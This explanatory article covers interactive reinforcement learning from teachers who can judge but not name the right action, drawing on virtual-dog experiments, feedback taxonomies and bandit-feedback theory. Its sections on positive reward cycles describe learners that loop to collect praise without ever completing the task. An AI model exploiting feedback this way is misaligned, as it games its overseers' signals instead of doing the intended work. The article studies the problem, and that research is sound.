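# Interactive reinforcement learning from a teacher who can judge but not name the right action

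## Teaching by judgement instead of instruction

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person trains a machine by reacting to what it does. The machine may be a robot, a character in a video game or a program that writes text. It tries something, the person responds with approval, a score or a choice between two attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that later attempts earn a better response. Researchers call the person the teacher (some papers prefer trainer, annotator or evaluator) and the machine the learner. The teacher writes no code, and in the simplest version says only how good or bad the learner's behaviour was, never what it should have done.

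Animal trainers work under roughly this restriction. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite guide dogs, and animals that locate mines at sea or detect cancer, as proof that people can teach complex behaviour with simple positive and negative signals. These examples only show that the method works on animals. The same paper reports that traditional learning algorithms had only limited success when a person supplied the signals, so researchers began to design new algorithms.

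TAMER, an early example, is a framework in which trainers shape an agent's behaviour by giving only positive and negative feedback (Knox and Stone, 2010, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) moved to larger problems, Atari games and simulated robots, and asked people to compare two short clips instead of marking single actions. Developers of language models then adopted comparisons on a large scale. Comparisons are now so common that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as if feedback could only mean preferences (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*).

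### A dog, a path and a garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used a teaching task small enough to work through by hand. People on a crowdsourcing site trained virtual dogs to reach a house by keeping to a path and staying out of the garden. After the dog walked one tile, the person chose a point on a continuous scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, up to a few treats. The scale let people judge the dog's move but not tell it which way to turn.

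Picture the yard as nine tiles:

```
path     path     path
path     garden   path
start    garden   house
```

The dog's *state* is the tile it stands on. Its *actions* are single steps up, down, left or right. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may be definite (always go up from the start) or involve chance (go up half the time). The teacher has a target policy in mind, which takes the dog up twice, right twice, and down twice into the house.

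Training repeats a loop in which the dog takes a step and the teacher sees where it was, what it did and where it ended up, then responds. The response changes the dog's policy, by whatever method the designer has chosen, and the dog steps again. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of this work, records a session as a growing list of states, actions and marks, with each mark between −1 and +1. A learning strategy turns that list into a policy, and a teaching strategy turns it into a way of giving marks. In the paper, one teaching strategy counts as better than another if the learner acquires more of the target policy earlier.

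The teacher sees the learner's actions but not the policy that produces them. This hardly matters in a nine-tile yard, where Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight game days. Their daily estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the skill the experimenters had programmed in. With a robot that has dozens of joints, the teacher sees a much smaller share of what the learner might do.

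The remaining terms concern numbers. A *reward* is a number that the learner tries to collect as much of as possible over time. Suppose that stepping into the house is worth 10, stepping onto a garden tile costs 4, and any other step is worth nothing. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

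Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every further step the learner has to wait. With γ = 0.9, the six steps along the path earn $0.9^5 \times 10$, or about 5.9. Cutting straight across the bottom row takes two steps and earns $-4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 5$, so the path wins. With γ = 0.5, the path earns about 0.3 and the shortcut earns 1, so a reward-collecting dog tramples the flowers. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the learner's behaviour depends partly on how far ahead it looks, which a teacher who gives marks may not know.

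An *action value*, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy π from then on. Say γ is 0.9 again, and the dog at the start tile goes up half the time and right, into the garden, the other half. Say also that after either first step it heads for the house without further mistakes. Then going up has an action value of 5.9 and going right has one of 5. The dog's average prospect from that tile, the state value $V^\pi(s)$, lies halfway between, at 5.45. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

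$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of going up is about +0.45, and that of going right is about −0.45. Once the dog learns to go up every time, its expected return rises to 5.9 and the advantage of going up falls to zero, although going up is as good a move as before. An action value measures the return that follows a step, while an advantage measures how much better that step is than the dog's current average behaviour. A teacher who says "good dog" might be judging the step in either way.

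The rewards of 10 and −4 were assumed for the arithmetic. A dog in the experiment by Ho and colleagues gets only the teacher's marks. Because a mark is a number, a designer can feed it to a standard algorithm as reward, but the algorithm will then plan ahead to collect marks. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work.

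### Evaluation and instruction

Textbooks on reinforcement learning distinguish two kinds of training information. Purely *evaluative feedback* rates the action the learner took without revealing whether a better one existed. Purely *instructive feedback* identifies the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Instruction is the basis of supervised learning, in which a program studies examples that include the right answers. A learner that receives only evaluations has to try actions to find out about them.

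Suppose a dog on the middle tile of the top row steps down into the garden. An owner who instructs calls "right", while an owner who evaluates scolds the dog, which still leaves it two moves, left and right, one of which leads back the way it came. The dog has to try again and wait for the owner's judgement. When there are more actions to choose from, a single "no" rules out a smaller share of them.

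In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) found that some papers use "feedback" to mean evaluation and others use it to mean correction, so they proposed a tree of terms. They define advice as any signal a teacher can send without performing the task. General advice, such as a written rule, is given before training. Contextual advice applies to a particular moment and is either guidance about the next action or feedback about the last one. Feedback is evaluative if it grades the action and corrective if it also tells the learner what the right action was. Preferences between two recorded attempts count as evaluative in this scheme because the teacher ranks behaviour without prescribing any.

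Demonstration falls outside the tree because the teacher has to carry out the task. When the teacher can do that, demonstration is often the better choice. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) say in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* that when teachers are available and can transfer their knowledge, recorded demonstrations are preferable to reinforcement learning, which brings extra problems of design, safety and data. A program can copy the demonstrator's actions directly, which is called behavioural cloning, or it can work out a reward that would explain those actions and then train on that reward, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

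Both methods need someone who can produce the behaviour in a form the learner can use. Celemin and colleagues describe a correspondence problem between the space in which a teacher can demonstrate and the one in which the robot acts. For example, a person has no obvious way to show a six-legged robot which joint to bend. Even a perfect demonstration of following a path doesn't show a learner how to return after straying from it. Judgements avoid this gap because the teacher gives them on the learner's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

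For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward, so the designer needs a teacher. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. The cook can judge the eggs by looking in the pan, but a written reward would have to be a formula that turns sensor readings into a high value when the eggs are as the cook wants them. With a rough formula, the robot might score well without making the eggs the cook wants.

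### Why a teacher might not name the right action

Three quite different predicaments lie behind the phrase "cannot name the correct action", and they cause different trouble later on.

Sometimes the teacher knows the right action but has no way to communicate it. The people who trained the virtual dogs had read the instructions and could see the whole yard, so any of them could have drawn the route, but they could only give feedback on a numerical scale of treats and shocks. The difficulty is in interpreting that number. A learner may treat praise as a reward to accumulate, and then walk in circles to get more of it. The teacher may praise a mediocre step because it is better than yesterday's, then scold the same step next week. Such a teacher makes few mistakes about the task, so a better way of interpreting the feedback can recover much of what the number seems to leave out.

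A teacher may also recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can only recognise the desired behaviour, and in one of their demonstrations a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. A person can recognise a backflip on sight but could not list the forces to apply at each joint, about fifty times a second, to produce one. No improvement to the interface would help, because the teacher has no instruction to give. The learner has to discover the action by search, and the teacher has to notice when one failed attempt was slightly better than another. A backflip is unusually easy to recognise, so the example leaves open how far people can judge what they cannot do.

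The hardest situation is that of a teacher who watches and is still unsure. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a task description of one or two sentences, then pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Raters could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The program dropped the pairs they couldn't compare. This is a sensible way to keep guesses out of the data, but it leaves the reward model (the function that learns to predict the teacher's judgements and then serves as the learner's reward) without evidence on those cases. In the yard, the equivalent is an owner at a window with a hedge in the way. The owner sees the dog leave the start tile, disappear, and turn up at the house, but can't tell whether it used the path. Praise for arriving would reward the shortcut just as well. This kind of uncertainty leads to plain errors, disagreements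 between teachers, and learners whose behaviour looks better to the teacher than it is.

These are situations, not types of people. Metz and colleagues use a household robot as the running example in their 2024 framework, and its owner could easily face all three situations in one afternoon. The owner knows which shelf the book belongs on but has only a thumbs-up button. The owner can see that a shirt is well folded without knowing how to fold one with a two-fingered gripper. The owner cannot tell by looking whether the new cleaning fluid will harm the table. A system that treats every thumbs-down from this person the same way ignores these differences.

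### What each form of feedback asks of the teacher

When a teacher can judge but not name the right action, only some forms of feedback are useful. Metz and colleagues reviewed 141 papers for their framework and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. One is the teacher's intent: to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or nothing deliberate, as when someone grimaces. Others cover whether the judgement is absolute or relative to another attempt, whether it concerns a single step, a segment (a recorded stretch of behaviour) or a whole episode, and whether it is about something the teacher saw or imagined. The framework also covers who starts the exchange, which affects how to interpret silence. Silence may mean agreement if teachers choose when to respond, but it means something else if the system has just asked them for feedback.

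Their framework puts numerical scores for single steps and for whole segments in the same class because the learning program handles them in much the same way. Scoring a single step requires more foresight from the teacher, who must know where the dog's first step leads to score it but need only see how the whole walk went to score the walk.

Corrections don't fit neatly into either taxonomy. Najar and Chetouani treat a correction as naming the right action, and Metz and colleagues class it as instructive because the teacher has to imagine an alternative. But "more to the left" is also a correction, and it names no action. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a correction more loosely, as a change that improves the learner's behaviour but need not make it the best possible, though the corrections in its simulations came from expert programs.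 *CueLearner* (2025) uses this looser kind of correction. Its teachers choose from a few relative cues without needing to know the optimal action, and the cues give more information than a score because they indicate how to improve. The table is limited to corrections of this kind and feedback that only judges or describes.

| Form of feedback | Example in the yard | What the teacher must know |
|---|---|---|
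| Mark on one action | "Good dog" after a single step | Whether that step, from that tile, serves the task, which includes knowing where it leads |
| Rating of a segment | 7 out of 10 for a whole walk | How good the walk was, on a scale that stays the same from walk to walk; not which step spoiled it |
| Comparison | "The second walk was better" | Which of two attempts is better; no scale, and no idea of the best possible walk |
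| Correction short of the right action | "Further from the flowers" | Which direction of change would help; not how far to go, nor the best action |
| Description | "Garden tiles are bad" | Which features of a situation matter, and whether they are good or bad; no particular walk |

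## What is lost when the teacher says only right or wrong

Suppose an owner wants to teach a dog a routine of ten moves. At each step the dog can sit, spin, bow or bark, and only one of the four is right. The owner knows the routine and never misjudges a move. If the owner can name the right move, ten names are enough to teach the whole routine. If the owner can only say right or wrong, the dog may have three moves rejected at a step before only the right one is left, so the routine can take up to 30 rejections. A dog that tries the moves in random order gets an average of 1.5 rejections per step, or 15 in all.

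Naming the right move out of four equally likely ones supplies two bits of information. The first mark of "right" or "wrong" supplies about 0.81 of a bit on average, because "wrong" is the likelier answer and carries less information. With 100 moves, the first mark would supply 0.08 of a bit out of 6.6. But once the owner says "right", the dog knows as much about that point as if the owner had named the move.

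Now suppose the owner waits until the end and says only whether the entire routine was right. There are $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible routines, and each "wrong" rules out only one. On average the dog would need about half a million attempts. A dog with nine moves right hears the same word as a dog with none right, so it can't tell whether it is getting closer.

Most of this difficulty disappears if the owner still waits until the end but then announces how many moves were right. Suppose the dog performs any routine, hears "three", and changes its first move. If the total rises, the new move is right. If it falls, the old one was right. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and one more attempt decides between the remaining two. This takes at most two attempts per point after the first performance, or 21 performances for the whole routine. Most of the million attempts were therefore due to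 withholding partial credit, and very few to the delay.

### What the count takes for granted

The figure of 30 assumes that each point has only one right move. If two of the four moves are acceptable, the dog finds one of them after at most two rejections. But approval can then end the search too early, so that the dog learns that bowing is acceptable but not that spinning would have been better.

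It also assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes. If one mark in ten is wrong, a single rejection no longer rules out a move. Asking three times about each move and taking the majority lowers the error rate to 2.8 per cent, but it triples the number of questions, and with 40 moves to check (four at each of ten points) the dog would still get about one wrong verdict. Repeating the question helps only if the mistakes are independent, because an owner who has misremembered the routine will give the same wrong mark all three times.

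The dog in the example doesn't generalise, so what it learns at the sixth point doesn't help it at the seventh. If it had reason to believe that the routine repeats one move throughout, three rejections would settle all ten points, and so would naming the move once. Generalisation reduces the feedback needed in both kinds of teaching, though not necessarily by the same factor.

Finally, the dog can return to each point as often as it likes. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the learner can't. In an epidemic, each patient responds to exactly one drug, and the doctor learns only whether the chosen drug worked for that patient. The next patient is a different case, so knowing that a drug failed is useful only if patients are similar enough for the result to apply to others.

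### The price of right-or-wrong marks

Learning theorists have studied this loss in a simplified setting. In each round, the learner sees a case, picks one of $k$ labels, and is told only whether that label was right. They call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, where a player sees only the payout of the lever they pulled. In the full-information version, the learner sees the right label after every round. A label corresponds to an action, but it doesn't influence which case comes next, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of being told only right or wrong.

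*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) measures this loss as the number of mistakes the best learner makes with marks divided by the number the best learner makes with labels. Without generalisation, the paper's worst-case counts for a learner that doesn't randomise match those of the routine. With ten cases and four labels, the learner makes 10 mistakes if it sees labels and 30 if it sees marks. Randomising can at best halve the 30, which again gives an average of 15.

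The more interesting results let the learner generalise, because it knows that the right answers follow some rule from a given set, as a dog knows that routines repeat. Daniely and Halbertal prove that, for any set of rules in which one is never wrong, a learner told only right or wrong can limit its mistakes to $8k \log k$ times those of a learner told the right answer, where $k$ is the number of possible answers. Their algorithm tracks groups of rules that could still contain the right one, and gives the collection a capacity that weights each group by how hard it would be to learn. Each mistake removes at least a fraction $1/(2k)$ of the capacity, which starts at a finite value and cannot fall below 1 while a correct rule remains, so the number of mistakes is limited. For four possible answers the bound is a factor of about 44, too loose to be useful next to the 3 in the example, but it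 shows that the factor can't grow much faster than the number of possible answers.

Long (2017), in *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback*, tightened the bound on this factor to roughly $k \ln k$ when $k$ is large. *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2021) repaired a flawed proof that some sets of rules reach that factor. So relations between cases can raise the factor above the $k-1$ of a learner that doesn't generalise, even though they lower the number of mistakes. These bounds apply to learners that don't randomise. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) proves that the factor for learners that do is at most proportional to $k$, and that this bound is also the best possible.

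In most real tasks no available rule is perfect, and theorists then count *regret*, the mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the set. Daniely and Halbertal show that marks multiply the regret by at most about $\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithms. That is gentler than $k$, partly because even the learner who sees labels now has a hard time. For small sets of rules the price can nearly disappear, as Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, discovered. With $N$ rules and $T$ rounds, the regret is of order

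$$\min\left(N + \sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{kT \log N}\right).$$

With 10,000 labels, a million rounds and 1,000 candidate rules, the first expression gives a regret of 2,000 and the second gives 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that sees every label would have a regret of 1,000. The first expression is much smaller than the second because the learner has few rules to tell apart, however many labels there are. With a large set of rules, the full factor of $\sqrt{k}$ returns, and Erez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it.

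In all of these results, an adversary chooses the cases. If the cases come at random from a fixed source, the simplest strategy is to guess labels at random. A guess is right once in $k$ tries on average, so about $k$ marked cases yield one labelled case. Hanneke and colleagues improve on this by narrowing the choice in stages. Their algorithm first learns to shortlist about half the labels for any case, almost always including the right one. It then guesses only from the shortlist to learn one half as long, and repeats this until one label is left. The researchers also identify the quantity that determines how many cases a learner needs. With named labels, it is the number of cases on which the rules can vary independently, in a certain sense. With marks, it is the total number of alternative labels across those cases. For the ten-move routine, the quantity is 10 with named labels and 3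 × 10 = 30 with marks.

Counting marks ignores how long each one takes, and marking an answer right or wrong may take the teacher much less effort than naming the right one. Hanneke and colleagues point out that answering "Is this an image of a horse?" is much quicker than finding the right entry in a long list of categories. If a person can give ten marks in the time it takes to name one label, teaching with marks is faster even when it takes three times as many marks as labels. A teacher who can't name the label at all can only give marks, so the comparison doesn't apply.

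### Having to try

*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) uses web advertising to show why a learner told only whether it was right or wrong has to experiment. A system places an advert beside a search query, and the user clicks or ignores it. If the user ignores it, the system never learns which advert would have been right. If the system keeps showing the advert it currently rates best, it will not discover a better one.

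The Banditron algorithm adapts the Perceptron, an old method that learns from named labels. The Perceptron keeps a list of weights for each label and picks the label whose weights best match the features of the case. After a mistake, it adds the features to the weights of the right label and subtracts them from those of the label it picked. A learner told only "wrong" can do the subtraction, but it can't do the addition because the right label hasn't been named.

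The Banditron usually chooses the label it scores highest, but in a fixed share of rounds it picks one at random. With four labels and a share of 20 per cent, it tries each of the other labels one time in twenty. When one of these is right, the Banditron adds the input's features, multiplied by 20, to that label's weights, to make up for the nineteen times it would have missed that label. It also subtracts the features from the top label's weights in every round, so a correct top label is penalised whenever the algorithm tries another, and later approvals have to reverse the penalty. On average the update equals the Perceptron's, but when the top label is wrong, a single update usually omits the addition to the right label and otherwise makes it twenty times too large.

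This noise slows learning. According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the Banditron's regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, while the regret of the Perceptron, which is given the labels, grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds that is 10,000 against 1,000, again ignoring constants. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) notes that if a linear rule separates the labels, the Perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes however long it runs, but the bound on the Banditron's mistakes still grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Some of the slowdown was due to the Banditron itself, since *Efficient Online Bandit Multiclass Learning with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Regret* (2017) reduced the general rate to about $\sqrt{T}$ with a method that is still practical to compute.

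A learner that copies a demonstrator can get a move right the first time, but one that is told only right or wrong must sometimes try actions it doesn't expect to work, whatever algorithm it uses. On a physical robot, each of these attempts takes time and may break something. In a task with many steps, the learner must also reach a situation before it can try anything there. If one bad move ended the dog's routine, a dog acting at random would reach the tenth point about once in 260,000 attempts. Judging each move solves this problem, because the dog can repeat the moves already approved and experiment only at the next one.

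### One mark for many actions

When the teacher gives a single mark for a whole walk, the learner has to work out which steps earned it, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. The learner has a full record of its behaviour, but as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the problem, that record doesn't show whether each step was correct. A dog that strays from the path, returns to it and reaches the house may hear "good dog" for the whole trip, including the detour.

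*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that receives only the sum of the rewards at the end of each walk. Each total gives an equation for the values of the steps in that walk. Suppose a walk using steps A and B scores 3, a walk using A and C scores 5, and one using B and C scores 4. Then A must be worth 2, B 1 and C 3. Real totals are noisy, so the learner uses least squares, which finds the step values that come closest to satisfying all the equations together. It then chooses its next walk partly to collect reward and partly to try combinations it is unsure about.

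For sequential tasks, regret is the total shortfall in return compared with always using the best policy. Efroni and colleagues prove that regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. This result depends on the learner having a record of the states and actions it went through. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, prove that if the learner sees only each episode's return, its worst-case regret grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

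A teacher could also stop the learner a few times per episode and mark each part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that how much this helps depends on the kind of mark. If the teacher gives the total reward for each segment, dividing an episode into more segments makes little difference. The learner gets more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects nearly cancel when the learner is estimating the return of the whole episode.

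If the teacher gives only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the number of segments matters a lot. Du and colleagues assume that the chance of a thumbs-up rises with the segment's total reward $x$ along an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose each good step in a ten-step walk is worth 1 and each bad step is worth 0. A perfect walk totals 10 and gets a thumbs-up 99.995 per cent of the time. A walk with one bad step totals 9 and gets one 99.988 per cent of the time, so the learner can't tell the two apart. If the teacher marks each step separately, a good step gets a thumbs-up 73 per cent of the time and a bad one 50 per cent, a difference the learner can detect within a few dozen marks.

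Their guarantee on the regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward or penalty for one step, and $m$ the number of segments. With 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.5, the values in their experiments, the factor is about 72 billion for one mark per episode, 3.5 for twenty marks and 1.3 for a hundred. An episode can only go so badly, so a factor of 72 billion just means that the guarantee has become empty. But Du and colleagues also prove that over enough episodes every algorithm must pay nearly the same exponential factor on some tasks. In simulations with nine states and five actions, regret under thumbs-up marks fell steeply as they added segments. Under totals, in a smaller simulation, it stayed almost flat.

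Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both findings to learners that generalise between states, and asked whether it helps to cut an episode at well-chosen moments. In their analysis, segments of equal length do best. But the analysis assumes that the teacher judges equally well wherever the cuts fall. People may judge a car's handling of a whole junction more reliably than an arbitrary ten seconds of driving, and in that case cuts at natural boundaries such as these could still work better.

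Whole-episode totals also do surprisingly well with recorded data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that learning from them needs no more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, apart from a factor that grows moderately with the length of the episode. The recordings must include the individual steps of good behaviour often enough, but they needn't include good behaviour from start to finish. If a dog performs a ten-move routine at random, the right move appears at each point in one recording out of four, and the result depends on that frequency, even though the complete routine appears in only one recording out of 1,048,576.

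An all-or-nothing outcome can still give partial credit if it depends partly on chance. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a task much like the dog's routine, with two actions at each step and a final outcome of either zero or the maximum. Each better action slightly raises the chance of the maximum. In a ten-step version where only right moves count, going from five right moves to six would raise that chance from 50 to 60 per cent, a difference that a learner needs a few hundred attempts to detect with confidence. An owner who says "wrong" to everything short of perfection responds to five right moves and six in the same way, so the dog cannot learn from the feedback that six is better.

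These favourable results have limits when the learner must gather its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that a final total is nearly as good as step-by-step rewards if a single, sufficiently varied collection of experience could cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on $d$ features of the situation. The number of episodes needed to learn these tasks grows like $d^2$ with a reward for each step, but exponentially in $d$ with only the total.

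Chen and colleagues also describe how a learner can get stuck. It fits a reward function to the totals it has seen, then follows the plan that looks best under that function. If the function is wrong about places the learner hasn't visited, the plan may keep it from trying the paths whose totals would correct the error, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm chooses the reward function and the action values together, picking the combination that predicts the most reward while still fitting the totals seen so far. The learner then heads for places that might be good, and the totals it receives there either confirm the prediction or correct it.

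## Praise and blame as reward to be collected

The simplest way to use a teacher's praise and blame is to treat them as reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This approach doesn't require a theory of what teachers mean by them.

The idea that praise and blame act as reward has a long history in psychology. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue against it but explain its appeal. Animals from sea slugs to chimpanzees repeat what brings them something good and avoid what hurts them, and the human brain processes material rewards and friendly faces in similar regions. The mechanism that lets a child learn from a hot stove may therefore also explain how the child learns from a scolding.

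Treating praise and blame as reward to be collected suits a teacher who can't name the right action, mainly because the learner does the looking ahead. Suppose the owner in the yard marks only outcomes, with +1 for entering the house and −1 for each step onto a garden tile. With γ = 0.9, the path is worth about 0.59 from the start tile and the shortcut −0.1, so the dog takes the path, although the owner never marked a path tile. In a bigger yard, the dog could also find a way round an obstacle, and it might find a better route than the owner had in mind.

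Ho and colleagues (2019) tested simulated teachers of roughly this kind, which rewarded the goal highly and punished entering the garden or walking backwards. These teachers eventually taught the task to every type of learner in the study. So marks can work as reward, but with human teachers this depends on whether they choose the marks well.

### A loop that pays better than the house

Most owners would praise progress too. Say the dog gets +1 for each step along the path towards the house and 0 for stepping back, and the day ends when it goes in. The dog is now on the last path tile, one step from the door. Going in earns 1, and after that there is nothing more to earn. But the dog can also step back for nothing, step forward for another 1, and repeat this for ever, which earns

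$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + 0 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

This is more than 1 whenever $\gamma^2 + \gamma > 1$, that is, when γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth about 4.7, and at γ = 0.99 about 50. A dog that plans ahead therefore stays outside, shuttling between two tiles. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*, or a positive circuit. Each of the owner's marks is a fair comment on one step, but the dog stays in the loop because it adds them up.

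The owner could offer a treat at the door, but it would have to be worth 4.7 times as much as ordinary praise at γ = 0.9, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99. The owner could instead punish retreat. With a penalty of $p$ for each step back, the loop is worth $(\gamma - p)/(1-\gamma^2)$, which falls below 1 only when $p$ is greater than $\gamma^2 + \gamma - 1$, or 0.71 at γ = 0.9. A scolding half as strong as the praise leaves the loop worth 2.1, and a full-strength scolding for two retreats out of three averages 0.67, which is still too little. The required penalty approaches 1 as γ does. An owner who doesn't know γ can't calculate it, but a penalty as large as the praise for an advance would be enough to break this particular loop.

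Limiting the length of the day doesn't help much, because the dog can shuttle until just before time runs out and then go into the house. A better learning algorithm doesn't help either, because it will find the loop, which a weak learner may overlook and so end up in the house. Ho and colleagues prove that if the marks stay fixed and some loop yields a higher return than the target behaviour, a learner that maximises return will not settle on the target, since by definition it settles on whatever yields the most.

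### How untrained people give marks

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each, such as picking up the eggs or using the spoon on the bowl. People dragged the mouse up for a positive mark or down for a negative one, anywhere between −1 and +1, which Sophie's algorithm treated as reward. They could also click on an object to attach a mark to it. The instructions described the marks as feedback and said that people could not tell Sophie what to do.

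Many of them tried to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Leaving it there was no part of baking a cake, so these marks only make sense as hints about what to pick up next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object marks to the object Sophie had used last. A learner that treats marks as reward will credit such a hint to its last action. For example, if Sophie has just put down the flour when the person rewards the bowl, the credit goes to putting down the flour.

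On average, 69.8 per cent of a person's marks were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly, so her improvement doesn't explain the preference. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to motivate her, or may have given up on blame because it produced no visible reaction. People also changed how they taught as they got to know the learner. They gave more marks per action as the session went on, and in interviews they said this was because they had realised the marks were helping. Many stopped attaching marks to objects once they noticed that this made no difference. These changes conflict with the usual algorithms' assumption that the reward for a given action stays the same.

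All but one of the 18 still taught Sophie the recipe, so these habits didn't ruin the training. People could train Sophie for as long as they liked, and her discount factor was only 0.75, so a mark ten steps ahead counted for about 6 per cent of its value. With that discount factor, a penalty of 0.31 would break the loop in the yard. The study is better evidence of what people try to convey than of how much harm this does to the training.

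The preference for praise shows up in other tasks. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined 46 earlier sessions in which people had trained a program to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of the trainers, 45 gave more praise than blame and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still praised them more than they blamed them. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) suspected that a cute robot would attract even more undeserved praise, and set up a study to test this in which people criticised a robot's movements. If they are right, making household robots look friendly could make them harder to train.

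### Teachers who keep paying for the loop

A preference for praise makes loops more likely, but teachers can create them without it. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people each watched 24 dogs make one move apiece, together covering every possible move in the yard. The people's marks averaged −0.03, showing no bias toward praise or blame, yet 36 of the 39 created at least one loop with a positive total reward.

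The researchers didn't want to assume how a dog would weigh a scolding against a treat, so they asked the participants. For example, 25 people thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two helpings of praise than nothing at all. A loop through the garden counted only if, by the person's own answers, the dog would gain from walking it. The dog earned an average of +1.20 from one such loop, which went three steps along the path and three back through the flowers.

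People gave feedback in two main ways. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 judged the tile instead of the step, so they praised a dog for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house. A dog that walks back and forth along the path is then rewarded in both directions. At +1 per step, its discounted return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at γ = 0.9, which is more than a single +1 at the door for every γ above zero.

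Ho and colleagues also tested whether the type of mark mattered, since a biscuit seems more like a payment and praise more like a message. Of the 40 people who could give only physical marks, from a shock to a biscuit, 36 created a loop, as did 35 of the 40 who could give only words.

An owner might still end up with sensible incentives by praising less once the dog knows the way. The 37 people who trained one dog for eight game days provided a test, because that dog improved regardless of the marks it got. After two perfect days, the loop through the garden still earned +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People did cut back, but slowly, and they were still giving about 0.43 for a correct step along the way, enough to keep other loops rewarding. A dog that sought to collect marks would have found a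 loop long before its first perfect day.

The last set of experiments used learners that actually responded to the marks. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained a virtual dog, or in one case a virtual four-year-old, for ten game days. One of six algorithms controlled each learner. Four maximised reward, and two treated each mark as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path. They were much more successful at getting the evidence-based learners to finish the task, while the reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise.

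People did not reduce their praise for correct steps when the learner exploited it. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the learners best at exploiting it, those that planned with a map of the yard. These learners were also harder to teach than the ones that formed habits by trial and error.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise and blame to communicate. Their experiments are strong evidence that people don't design marks for a reward maximiser, but weaker evidence of what people do intend. Someone who never thinks about sequences of steps would create the same loops, and the researchers had not predicted the habit of marking tiles. The virtual dogs also had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog may go in because it is tired or wants its dinner.

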